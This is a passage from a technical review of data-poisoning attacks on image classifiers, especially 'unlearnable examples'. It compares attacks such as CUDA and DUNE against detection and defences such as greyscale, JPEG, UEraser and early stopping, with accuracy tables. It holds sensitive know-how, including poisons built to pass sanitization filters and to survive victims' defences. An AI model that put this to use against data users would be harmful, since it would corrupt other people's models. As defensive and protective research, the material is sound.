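| ImageNet | Adversarial, class-targeted | 66.56% | 3.57% | 1.45% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Alignment | 93.16% | 68.15% | 55.34% | 43.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, plain | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | – |
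| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, class-targeted | 94.56% | 23.79% | 7.25% | – |

In every row, accuracy falls most over the first few increases in the perturbation limit. On ImageNet, the alignment attack lowers the victim model's accuracy by 28 percentage points at a limit of 8, and doubling the limit to 16 lowers it by only another 10. The class-targeted attack lowers accuracy by 63 points at a limit of 4, leaving almost none to lose at higher limits.

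The choice of attack can affect the damage more than the limit does. On ImageNet, the class-targeted attack at 4/255 leaves the victim with far lower accuracy than the alignment attack at 16/255. A small limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small, and an owner who wants to protect photographs may not need to alter them much.

The alignment figures also understate what an attacker could do within the same limit. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16/255, a variant that used an estimate of the harmful gradient lowered accuracy to 29.62%, while the full version lowered it only to 43.14%. At 4/255, the full version lowered accuracy more than the variant did. A curve of damage against the limit therefore partly reflects how well the algorithm worked at each limit.

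### Changes that a program can detect

A program that examines thousands of images together can easily detect a pattern too faint for people to see. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect dataset. Models this simple can't fit ordinary photographs well, so if the model labels more than 70% of its own training images correctly, the method classifies the dataset as poisoned.

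Another of their tests subtracts 0.5 from every pixel value of the training images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trains a larger network on the result. It then measures the network's accuracy on unshifted held-out images from the same suspect collection. The shift ruins most of what a network learns from ordinary photographs, but the poison's pattern survives. The results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 were as follows.

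| Training set | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% |
| Random pattern for each class | 100.0% | 99.13% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% |
| Error-maximising noise | 82.48% | 97.52% | 99.96% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% |

All the poisoned sets are above the threshold, and the clean one is well below it. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier did not detect the last two kinds of noise, but the two-layer network did.

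Reducing the limit doesn't necessarily hide the poison. A linear classifier still fitted 76.63% of the CIFAR-10 training images with error-minimising noise of 1/255, a change people can hardly ever see, and 93.15% with noise of 2/255. The robust version of the noise was harder to detect with a linear classifier, and stayed just below the detection threshold at 4/255.

The method tests whole datasets and can't pick out the poisoned images. In the shift test, the program caught all five kinds of poison tested when they covered 60% of the training set, but only one at 20%. The 70% threshold suits difficult datasets. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression classified about 90% of clean MNIST test digits correctly, so the same threshold would probably raise a false alarm on a clean set of digits. CUDA may be harder to detect with a linear classifier because its changes don't separate into classes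 as neatly as additive noise does.

Attacks that poison only a few images need a different test. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, compare a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on suspect data. For a given image, each model produces a set of plausible labels, leaving out any label that would make the image look unusual compared with other examples. If the two sets share no labels, the test reports the image as poisoned.

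The guarantee comes from a statistical argument. For a threshold ε between 0 and 1 (here a probability, not a pixel limit), each model's set of plausible labels misses the true label with probability at most ε. If the two datasets were independent and neither had been tampered with, both sets would contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)². The chance that they share no label would therefore be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 10% when ε is 0.05. An attack that is effective in Esfandiari and colleagues' sense makes the attacker's label the only plausible one for the poisoned model and an implausible one for the clean model, so the two sets can't overlap.

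In experiments with visible patches on 1% of CIFAR-10, the test missed between 1.2% and 1.4% of patched images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It also worked on Witches' Brew, an attack that makes small changes to images without changing their labels, with a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate. But the attack succeeded in only 35% of trials, so these results don't show how well the test works against Witches' Brew at its strongest. The theorem covers attacks that make a model give a chosen wrong label, so it doesn't apply to poison that lowers overall accuracy.

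### Poison that has to pass a filter

If the victim uses a program to remove suspicious data, the attacker can build that program into the feasible set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, study an attacker who adds new examples to a clean training set. The victim gives each example an anomaly score s(x, y) and discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores. The attacker's examples must come from

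F = { (x, y) : s(x, y) < τ_y }

where τ_y is the cut-off for class y. In the simplest filter, s is the Euclidean distance between the example and the average of its class. This uses the same norm as before but for a different purpose. A perturbation limit keeps each poisoned image near its own original, while the filter only keeps it near the centre of its class, and the example needs no original at all.

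Four other filters score an example by its position along the line between two class averages, by how badly a model fits it, by how far it lies from the main directions in which the data vary, or by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker can evade the last of these by putting many poisoned examples in almost the same place, so that each has close neighbours and none looks isolated. For a linear classifier with two classes, Koh and colleagues prove that copies of just two poisoned examples, one from each class, can produce any model that a more varied poisoned set could, if the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points).

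Unlike a pixel limit, a filter can change in response to the attack. The victim computes the class averages from clean and poisoned data together, so adding poison shifts F. Koh and colleagues mostly ignore this shift, which is small when poison makes up only 3% of the data. They project each example onto an F computed from clean data. Updating F during the attack raised the victim's error by only a few more percentage points.

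Their attacks worked against all five filters. Adding 3% poison raised the test error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. On MNIST, the only image dataset of the three, the error rose from 7.5% to 13.7% against the filter that uses the model's loss, and to 15.2% against the one that uses distance from the class average. An older version of one attack, which accounted for only some of the filters and didn't cluster its examples, could not raise the spam classifier's error above 11% when the victim used a filter the attack hadn't accounted for.

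These attackers knew the clean training data, the victim's training procedure and the test set. When they no longer knew the test set, the error from the strongest attack on the spam filter fell from 23.7% to 19.0%, so most of the damage remained. They were also less restricted in how their examples could look to people than attackers with a pixel limit. F doesn't require a digit to be legible or its label to look right, or an email made of word counts to make sense to a reader. An attacker who faces both a filter and a human inspector can use only examples that satisfy both, so they can do at most as much damage as an attacker who faces only one of them.

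## Which validation images show the damage, and what if they are transformed too?

A poisoned model's measured accuracy can range from near zero to near 100%, depending on the test images. Sadasivan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 images blurred with CUDA, which uses a different filter for each class. The models averaged 21.34% accuracy on clean test images. When the researchers blurred each test image with the filter for its own class, the same models reached 99.91%, well above what an unpoisoned ResNet-18 reaches on clean images. When they instead used the filter for the next class in the list, accuracy fell to 2.53%.

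### Accuracy with two transforms

Let A(T, S) be the accuracy of a model trained on images transformed by T and measured on validation images transformed by S. The transform I leaves images unchanged, g is an operation the victim chooses, such as conversion to greyscale, and gT is poisoning followed by g.

| Training images | Validation images | Accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | A(I, I) | ordinary performance |
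| Poisoned | Clean | A(T, I) | the damage in the outer problem |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | A(T, T) | how well the model handles more images from the poisoned collection |
| Clean | Poisoned | A(I, T) | whether the poison also works as adversarial examples |
| Clean, then g | Clean, then g | A(g, g) | what g costs when there is no poison |
| Poisoned, then g | Clean | A(gT, I) | the damage left after the victim applies g in training |
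| Poisoned, then g | Clean, then g | A(gT, g) | the same for a victim who also applies g to every image the finished model receives |

Only the second row matches the outer problem defined at the start. An attacker who wants a low A(T, I) may not mind a high A(T, T), and may even prefer one because it makes the poison harder for the victim to notice.

Matching the validation images to the training images can hide damage completely when every image gets the same transform. Suppose T swaps the red and blue values in all the training pictures. A network can learn the same thing from the swapped pictures as from the originals by exchanging its first-layer weights for red and blue, so A(T, T) equals A(I, I), apart from chance. A(T, I) may be lower, because the model was trained on orange skies and is now tested on blue ones. A victim who knows about the swap can avoid this loss by making the same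 swap in every image the model receives. Similarly, in the worked regression example, moving the validation point along with the training points removed nearly all the error.

In the shift test from Zhu and colleagues' work on detection, the network that reached only 49.08% without any poison was trained on shifted images and validated on unshifted ones. Subtracting a constant doesn't remove any information from an image, and a network can compensate for it in its first layer. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore probably came from the mismatch between training and validation images, and shifting both sets would probably have reduced accuracy much less.

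### A validation split from the poisoned collection

A victim who scrapes a poisoned collection and has no other images will usually split it at random, train on one part and validate on the rest. This measures A(T, T). Zhu and colleagues call a dataset unlearnable only if a model trained on it does well on poisoned validation images and badly on clean test images.

They measured accuracy on clean and poisoned validation images for five kinds of poison. It was between 10.02% and 15.27% on the clean images, close to guessing, and between 99.98% and 100% on the poisoned ones. A victim who checked only the poisoned images would release the model and discover the problem when users sent it ordinary photographs.

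A score of 100% on CIFAR-10 should itself raise suspicion, because a ResNet-18 normally reaches about 95%. But a victim with a new dataset doesn't know what score to expect, and a model can score nearly 100% on an easy task without any poison.

A victim who looks only at average accuracy can also miss the damage on clean validation images. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, poisoned the CIFAR-10 training images of trucks and left the other nine classes alone. The model recognised only 40 of 1,000 clean test images of trucks, and classified 674 as cars and 225 as aeroplanes. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was about 95%, so its overall accuracy was still 85.8%. A photographer who protects only their own subject may therefore prevent a model from learning to recognise it, while the victim sees only a slightly low overall accuracy.

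### Why a high matched score proves so little

Blurring a validation image with the filter for its class requires knowing the class. This causes label leakage: the blur reveals the label, so a model can reach perfect accuracy by detecting the filter, without using anything else in the picture.

*Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) tests whether a model responds to the perturbation or to the objects by applying different classes' perturbations to the test images. A model that responds only to the perturbation should score 100% when each image gets its own class's perturbation, 0% when it gets another class's, and 10% when the perturbation is picked at random from the ten classes. A model that responds only to the objects should score the same in all three tests.

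| Perturbation on the test images | CUDA | One-pixel shortcut | Autoregressive noise | Regions-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image's own class | 93.17% | 86.33% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Next class | 6.38% | 0.86% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Random class | 14.88% | 12.41% | 10.40% | 10.42% |

The one-pixel shortcut sets a single pixel, chosen for each class, to a fixed value. Autoregressive noise uses a different rule for each class to compute each value from its neighbours. Regions-4 adds a coarse grid of flat blocks. With autoregressive noise and Regions-4, the models behaved almost exactly as if the pictures were not there.

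The CUDA model was a little less dependent on the filter. A random filter belongs to the right class one time in ten, so the first two rows imply an accuracy of 0.1 × 93.17% + 0.9 × 6.38%, or about 15.1%, close to the observed 14.88%. In the second row the filter always belongs to a wrong class, so the model must have got some of its correct answers from the objects. Still, changing the filter changed the answer in the great majority of cases. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude from their own version of this test that an attacker could also use CUDA's filters as backdoor triggers.

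Leakage doesn't require a shared pattern for each class. Error-minimising noise computed separately for each picture lowers the loss for that picture's correct label, so the label still determines the direction of the change. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a model trained with this kind of noise scored 99.99% on poisoned validation images and 10.02% on clean ones.

The dependence on labels also explains why the victim can't cancel these poisons by transforming new images to match the training set, as they could with the swapped colours. At deployment, nobody knows the class of an incoming photograph, so the victim can't tell which filter to apply. Trying all ten filters wouldn't help either, because the model would mostly predict the class associated with each filter. A matched test can measure whether a model recognises objects only if the transform doesn't depend on the label.

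### Greyscale: a defence against coloured noise

Converting images to greyscale needs no labels, so the victim can do it to the training images and to every image the model receives later. In *Going Grayscale*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) magnified error-minimising noise and noticed that it varied little from place to place but differed a lot between the red, green and blue channels. They guessed that models were mainly learning these colour differences.

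Converting an image to greyscale removes differences in colour but keeps changes in brightness. The usual conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted sum, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A perturbation that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green changes this sum by only about 0.04, so it practically disappears. A perturbation that adds 8 to all three channels changes the sum by 8.

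On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, the conversion removed nearly all the damage:

| Victim's training method | Clean data | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.58% | 24.47% |
| Reducing each channel to 2 bits | 89.12% | 41.65% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 93.32% | 51.01% |
| Adversarial training | 85.30% | 84.75% |
| Greyscale | 93.04% | 90.06% |

The formula in *Going Grayscale* applies the conversion to the training images, but the paper doesn't specify whether the test images were grey too, so the 90.06% could be either A(gT, I) or A(gT, g). The 93.04% for clean data presumably comes from the same procedure, so the two figures can be compared in either case. The poison lowered accuracy by about three percentage points for a victim who used greyscale, compared with seventy for a victim who didn't.

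Greyscale doesn't work against every poison. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial poisoning, the method from Fowl and colleagues, still left the model with low accuracy at the end of training. Greyscale also failed on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it raised accuracy only from 4.88% to 8.52%, compared with 58.18% for clean grey images. They found that the published code for that experiment mistakenly gave all images of a class the same perturbation, which is much easier for a model to learn. After they corrected the mistake, the noise-generating algorithm no longer converged on the 100 classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether greyscale works there against separate perturbations for each image.

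They then adapted the attack, first by training the surrogate on grey images and forcing the noise to have the same value in all three channels. A victim trained on this poison reached 44.67% accuracy with greyscale and 43.34% without it. They suggest that this attack was weaker than the original against ordinary training because the clean images stayed fixed while the noise was being optimised. In a second version, they also cropped and mirrored the clean images at random during the optimisation, which pushed the noise towards patterns that vary across the picture. Accuracy fell to 24.98% with greyscale and 25.98% without it. The random crops and mirroring did not have this effect on their own, as the victim still reached 91.47% with greyscale.

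Planning for greyscale therefore barely weakened the attack, and the same poison worked whether or not the victim used greyscale. These figures are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of about six or seven points, so the difference between 24.98% and the original 24.47% is too small to be meaningful. The poison also worked on types of network other than the surrogate. When the attacker used an 11-layer VGG network as the surrogate, a ResNet-18 reached only about 11% accuracy, with or without greyscale.

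### Compression

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), three of the same researchers later tested simple compression against 12 poisons and argued against the belief that no practical countermeasure existed. The victim can convert images to greyscale, reduce the number of colour levels or save them as low-quality JPEG files. JPEG divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and discards much of the fine detail in each. This removes noise that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, while greyscale works better on tints that change gradually across the image.

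The main experiments in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* compressed only the training images, so their results are values of A(gT, I). A victim who also compressed the images at deployment might do somewhat better, because those images would then be more like the training images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, repeated the JPEG test against 12 earlier poisons and measured accuracy on clean test images. Without a defence, 11 of the poisons reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to between 9.42% and 31.41%. With JPEG compression, accuracy was between 78.91% and 81.58% for these 11, but only 43.31% for the twelfth, CUDA. The narrow range across the 11 suggests that most of their remaining loss in accuracy came from the compression itself.

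### Undoing an unknown blur

CUDA resists JPEG compression partly because blurring has already removed the fine detail that JPEG would remove. Kim and Sandoval-Segura therefore tried to restore some of that detail with a sharpening filter, which multiplies each pixel by 2.5 and subtracts 0.375 times each of its four direct neighbours. The weights add up to 1, so flat areas keep their brightness while edges become stronger.

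The victim doesn't know CUDA's filters and can't reverse them exactly. If the victim applies the same sharpening filter to every image, each class keeps its own recognisable blur, only slightly sharper. Random sharpening draws new filter weights from a normal distribution for each image, so images of the same class no longer share the same kind of blur.

Random sharpening alone helped little. A ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 23.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without sharpening and 29.01% with it. Accuracy rose to 78.53% when the victim also applied a frequency filter, which writes each image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and keeps only the lowest 30%. A fixed sharpening filter with the same frequency filter gave 72.60%, so the randomness contributed about six points, and most of the recovery came from combining sharpening with filtering. Kim and Sandoval-Segura describe applying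 both operations only to the training images.

Their results on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, separate the accuracy lost to the poison from the accuracy lost to the defence. Keeping only the lowest 30% of frequencies reduced accuracy on clean data from 72.80% to 54.16%. With CUDA's blur, random sharpening and the same frequency filter, accuracy was 52.58%. The poison therefore accounted for less than two points of the loss, and the victim's own filter for more than eighteen. Filtering the validation images as well might recover some of those eighteen points.

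Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, disturb the blur differently. For each pixel, their method, COIN, picks a random point up to two pixels away in each direction and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. This slightly jumbles the picture and makes its blur vary from place to place. COIN raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over four types of network, from 24.92% to 72.41%. Against the same poison, greyscale gave 23.44% and JPEG 41.65%. But on larger images from ImageNet, COIN reached only 37.48%, barely better than adversarial training at 36.60%.

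COIN also does almost nothing against some other poisons. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on error-minimising noise reached 19.49% accuracy with COIN, compared with 18.26% with no defence. A victim therefore has to know which poison they are dealing with before choosing COIN. Li, Wang and colleagues propose a detector that relies on CUDA images being unusually dark along their borders, probably because the filter treats everything outside the picture as black. The detector was right more than 85% of the time.

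### Many random operations at once

UEraser, the defence in *Learning the Unlearnable*, doesn't rely on knowing the poison. It puts each training image through three random operations: one changes brightness or contrast in cloud-like patches, one applies a common distortion such as a rotation or a colour change, and one shuffles the red, green and blue channels. For the first 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, the program makes five altered versions of each image and trains on the version with the highest loss. The victim solves

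minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over g of ℓ( f(g(T(x)); θ), y ) ]

where g ranges over the five sampled combinations. The reasoning is that a version with a high loss is probably one in which the shortcut no longer works, so the model has to learn something else from the picture. The method resembles adversarial training, but it changes images much more than a small pixel limit would allow and still leaves their content recognisable.

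Ordinary training reached 21.24% accuracy against error-minimising noise. Random combinations of the three operations raised this to 90.78%, and adding the search for the highest loss raised it to 93.38%. With the search running throughout 300 epochs of training, accuracy was 95.24%, slightly higher than the 94.78% for ordinary training on clean data. Strong random operations and longer training can improve a model on clean data too, so this difference doesn't mean that the poison helped, and 94.78% isn't the right upper limit for this victim's accuracy.

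The test images in these experiments were clean and untransformed, so the results are again values of A(gT, I). Applying the same random operations to the test images would make little sense here, because the operations are meant to teach the model to ignore distortions that ordinary photographs don't have.

No single operation was enough. Brightness changes alone gave 29.48%, and the common distortions alone gave 48.81%. Combining colour shuffling with the common distortions gave 69.24%, which fits the earlier finding that error-minimising noise depends on colour.

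Wang, Zhang and colleagues obtained only 82.08%, with a standard deviation of more than four points, when they ran UEraser against the same kind of noise. They describe training for 80 epochs, while Qin and colleagues report that even the faster version of their method needs more than 150 to converge. That may explain much of the gap. The headline figure of 95.24% therefore applies to a victim who is willing to train for a long time.

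### An attacker who expects a response

An attacker who expects the victim to process the images can write that into the problem. Let 𝒢 be a set of operations the victim might use, with a probability for each. The attacker now solves

maximise over T in C: the average over g in 𝒢 of E[ ℓ( f(h(x); θ*(T, g)), y ) ]

where θ*(T, g) minimises over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(g(T(xᵢ)); θ), yᵢ )

The operation h is applied to the images that the finished model receives. It equals g if the victim transforms these images in the same way as the training images, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The formula assumes that the victim picks one operation, such as greyscale, and applies it to every training image. If the victim instead draws a new random operation for each image, the average over g moves into the inner problem.

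Solving this exactly would require training a separate model for each operation. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* instead uses expectation over transformation, a method from research on adversarial examples that needs less computation. It trains one surrogate and searches for noise that keeps the loss low on several randomly transformed copies of each image instead of the original. Without this step, ordinary random cropping and mirroring could easily make the noise ineffective. But the objective is still a version of error minimisation, so it contains no clean validation images and no h.

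Averaging over a list of transformations protects the attacker only against those transformations. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a model trained on images with noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* reached 33.12% accuracy with ordinary training and 91.02% with UEraser, which uses colour shuffling and stronger distortions that the noise was not designed to withstand.

Including those operations didn't help the attacker much either. Qin and colleagues made new error-minimising noise while applying parts of UEraser to the surrogate's images. The most successful version lowered UEraser's accuracy from 93.38% to 89.07%. When they included all three operations, UEraser still reached 90.79%, and the poison became much weaker against ordinary training, whose accuracy rose from 21.21% to 44.26%. The attacker who planned for greyscale faced a single fixed operation and could move the pattern from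 colour into brightness. UEraser alters colour, brightness and position together, and differently each time, so few small perturbations can remain effective.

That experiment tested one type of noise at the usual limit. It doesn't show that no poison can survive UEraser.

An average is also too optimistic for an attacker whose victim can try several operations. Suppose a poison leaves the victim with 90% accuracy under greyscale and 10% under JPEG. If the attacker considers both equally likely, the average is 50%. But a victim who tries both and keeps the better model gets 90%. Against that victim, the attacker has to maximise the loss under the most effective operation:

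maximise over T in C: the minimum over g in 𝒢 of E[ ℓ( f(h(x); θ*(T, g)), y ) ]

The victim can make this choice only with clean validation images. If the validation images come from the poisoned collection, the ranking may be reversed, and the victim would then throw away the better model. A model that has learned the shortcut scores nearly 100% on these images, while one trained with a successful defence may score only about 90%, because it has to recognise the objects.

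### DUNE and the state of the contest in 2026

DUNE, the poison in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, combines two kinds of change so that no single operation removes both. The first is pixel noise of at most 8/255, which the attacker computes against five saved versions of a ResNet-18 to move the images of each class towards the class three places further down the list. The second is a colour shift that is the same for all images of a class. A search algorithm that doesn't use gradients chooses the amounts of red, green and blue.

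Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. A poison with only the pixel noise left a ResNet-18 at 18.68% accuracy when the victim used greyscale, but at 80.66% with JPEG compression. With only the colour shift, greyscale raised accuracy to 70.93% and JPEG raised it to 47.25%. In the same test, the complete method kept accuracy to 11.85% with greyscale and 31.18% with JPEG.

The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison, for DUNE and three older poisons.

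| Victim's defence | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | CUDA | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 31.41% | 25.48% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 82.81% | 49.32% | 24.96% |
| UEraser | 82.08% | 66.46% | 40.78% | 19.55% |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.37% | 46.35% | 28.66% | 12.81% |
| Greyscale | 89.09% | 20.99% | 22.89% | 10.18% |
| JPEG | 78.91% | 81.32% | 43.31% | 28.88% |
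| ECLIPSE | 82.07% | 86.33% | 34.18% | 57.49% |
| COIN | 19.49% | 78.24% | 72.02% | 19.21% |

Orthogonal projection removes from each image the directions that are most useful to a linear classifier for predicting the labels. ECLIPSE cleans the training images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as an average accuracy 14.95% to 50.82% lower than with earlier poisons. These figures are differences in percentage points between DUNE and 12 earlier poisons, on two types of network. DUNE's average was 23.29% with a ResNet-18 and 22.77% with a 19-layer VGG network. Each average covers one run without a defence and seven runs with a defence.

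For a victim who has clean validation images and can choose among the defences, the best result in each column matters more than the average. The best result is 89.09% against error-minimising noise, 72.02% against CUDA and 57.49% against DUNE. CUDA is the strongest of the 12 earlier poisons by this measure, so DUNE's lead is about 15 points, which is substantial but at the lower end of the published range.

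Combining simple operations reduces the lead further. When the victim normalised the colour channels of each image separately and then applied JPEG, a ResNet-18 trained on DUNE images reached 67.97% accuracy. The normalisation removes much of the colour shift, and JPEG removes much of the pixel noise. With the same combination, accuracy was between 79.22% and 81.89% for six older poisons, which did not include CUDA.

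DUNE is also allowed to change images more than most of the methods it is compared with. The 8/255 limit applies to the pixel noise but not to the colour shift, which is limited only by a penalty based on three measures of similarity. For one of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, the penalty applies only below 20 decibels. On its own, that would permit a typical change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255. The other two measures may well be stricter for many images. Even so, DUNE and the poisons that stay within 8/255 overall are not compared at equal visible change, and some of DUNE's strength may come from its larger feasible set.

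### Early stopping with trusted images

The victim can also use a small set of clean validation images to stop training before the poison takes full effect. After each epoch, the victim measures the model's accuracy on these images and saves the model if its accuracy is the highest so far. At the end, the victim keeps the last saved version. The victim doesn't need to know anything about the poison or change the training images.

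The set can be small because the differences in accuracy are large. With 100 clean images, the measured accuracy will usually be within about ten percentage points of the true value. That is too imprecise for comparing two good models, but it easily distinguishes a model with 70% accuracy from one with 20%.

However, the validation images must be clean. If they are poisoned too, accuracy on them keeps rising as the model learns the shortcut, so the victim would save the wrong version of the model.

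Early stopping works against poisons that a model learns slowly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on adversarial poisoning took several epochs to start using the perturbations. Before then, the models learned enough from the pictures themselves to classify clean images much more accurately than they did at the end of training. The same was true of error-minimising noise made with a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without convolutions. That noise reduced a ResNet-18's final accuracy to 21.55%, but stopping early could avoid much of the loss. Liu, Zhao and colleagues add that the original work on unlearnable examples reported the same pattern with random and error-maximising noise.

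Final accuracy can therefore give a misleading ranking of attacks. By that measure, adversarial poisoning beat everything else in the 2021 comparison, with 6.25%. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) objects that final test accuracy doesn't tell the whole story, and calls early stopping the simplest and most practical countermeasure. In the terms of the two-level problem, this victim doesn't use the parameters θ*(T) from the end of training. If θₜ(T) are the parameters after epoch t, the attacker has to solve

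maximise over T in C: the minimum over t of E[ ℓ( f(x; θₜ(T)), y ) ]

A poison that does well on this objective must take effect almost immediately and keep working until training ends. Some poisons come much closer to this than adversarial poisoning does. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), which proposes a more robust form of error-minimising noise, tests a victim who stops training early using validation sets with increasing shares of clean images. Accuracy recovered only to 57.48%, compared with 89.51% without the poison.

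## Why can changes too small to notice spoil what a model learns?

A change of 8 steps out of 255 is faint at any one pixel, but a classifier can add up the changes across the whole image. Suppose an attacker draws a random pattern of +8s and −8s for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, adds it to every picture of a cat and subtracts it from every picture of a dog. A classifier can multiply each value, measured from mid-grey, by the sign of the pattern at that position and add up the results. The pattern adds 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 to a cat's total and subtracts the same amount from a dog's. The picture itself contributes far less, because its values are unrelated to the pattern and mostly cancel out. If they typically lie 60 steps from mid-grey, their total is usually around 60 × √3,072, or about 3,300. The classifier can therefore tell the label from the sign of the overall total almost every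 time.

A network can easily find a faint pattern, but it is harder to say why the network relies on that pattern instead of what the image shows, and what the patterns in computed poisons consist of. One main explanation is that the perturbation contains real features of the wrong class, so training on it resembles training on wrong labels. The other is that the perturbation is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the training labels easily but is absent from clean images.

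### Features of the wrong class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples work because of non-robust features. These are patterns in ordinary photographs that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. Fowl and colleagues use this idea to explain adversarial poisoning. If the attacker alters a photograph of a dog until a clean model classifies it as a cat, the perturbation contains non-robust features of cats. The photograph is still labelled "dog", so the victim's model learns to associate those features with dogs and then classifies clean photographs of cats as dogs.

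Several of their experiments support this. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations. The network therefore still trains on the poisoned images, whereas TensorClog and error-minimising noise were designed to prevent training. Clean photographs act as adversarial examples for the poisoned model, since removing a change of at most 8/255 is enough to make it misclassify most of them.

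In the class-targeted version of the attack (pushing images of hens towards ostriches, for example), the victim's model confused the same pairs of classes as the attacker's model, even though the two were different networks.

In the most direct test, Fowl and colleagues kept the poisoned images but relabelled each one with the class that the attacker's model assigned to it. For example, a dog image that had been altered so that the model classified it as a cat was now labelled "cat". Training with the new labels raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%, even though a person would call nearly all of those labels wrong. A model trained on clean data reached 94.56%. The remaining gap is probably due in part to the original object, which is still visible in each image and contradicts the new label.

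Labels from a trained network carry some information about how that network divides up images, even when the images contain nothing useful. To check whether this alone explained the earlier result, Fowl and colleagues used the same network to label photographs of house numbers and trained a new model on those. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not comparable, so the altered images themselves must contain useful features.

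An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing, so the model must be using something in the clean picture to predict the wrong label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are real. It reports that they become largely useless in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, and calls them "more like paradigm-wise shortcuts". On this view, classifiers trained with labels use the cat features in a poisoned dog image, but those features are not a general property of cats. The relabelling result still stands, because the victim also trains with labels. But features of another class can't explain every poison, because a random pattern contains none and error-minimising noise moves an image towards its own label.

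### Shortcuts and linear separability

Shortcuts also occur without an attacker. Networks trained on photographs of cows in fields may fail to recognise a cow when the grass is missing. There is no agreed definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes three in current use, one of which covers any feature that small adversarial changes can disrupt. By that definition, Fowl and colleagues' cat features are also shortcuts. *SoK* (2026), a survey, uses the word more narrowly, for patterns that the attacker makes without following gradients. This narrower use excludes error-minimising noise.

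Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) tested the shortcut idea in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, using patterns simple enough to design by hand. In one version, the attacker sets a few pixel values to full brightness, in the same places for every image in a class. Changing an average of 22 of the 3,072 values in each image kept a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at or below 40%, compared with over 70% without the change. On ImageNet, the same method let a network fit up to 90% of the training images while its validation accuracy stayed below 30%. In another version, the attacker stamps the class number on each image in handwritten digits. Both kinds of change are visible, and the networks were not trained to the usual standard, so the experiment supports the shortcut idea but doesn't explain faint poisons.

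To test whether faint poisons work in the same way, we need a measure of how easy a pattern is to learn, usually linear separability. Two classes are linearly separable if some weighted sum of their values is above a threshold for every member of one class and below it for every member of the other. Suppose each perturbation has only two values, and the perturbations are (3, 1) and (2, −1) for cats and (−2, 1) and (−3, −1) for dogs. These are linearly separable because the first value is positive for cats and negative for dogs.

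In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) subtracted the clean images from the poisoned ones, gave each remaining perturbation the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from error-minimising noise, DeepConfuse and class-targeted adversarial poisoning, and 91.5% of those from plain adversarial poisoning. A linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of the clean images.

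They then made separable perturbations without optimisation. A program gives each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube, draws random points near that corner, and turns each point's coordinates into a grid of flat 8-by-8-pixel patches. With a typical change of 6 steps per value, this noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%. The program took less than three seconds to run, while error-minimising noise took about an hour to generate.

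Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is enough for an attack to succeed, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate number for every pixel value instead of using patches, accuracy stayed high for a victim who randomly cropped and mirrored the training images. The noise came from the same generator, so it should have been just as separable. But cropping can shift an image, and a shift of one pixel is enough to misalign a fine pattern, while a coarse one stays mostly aligned.

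### Poisons made with a linear classifier

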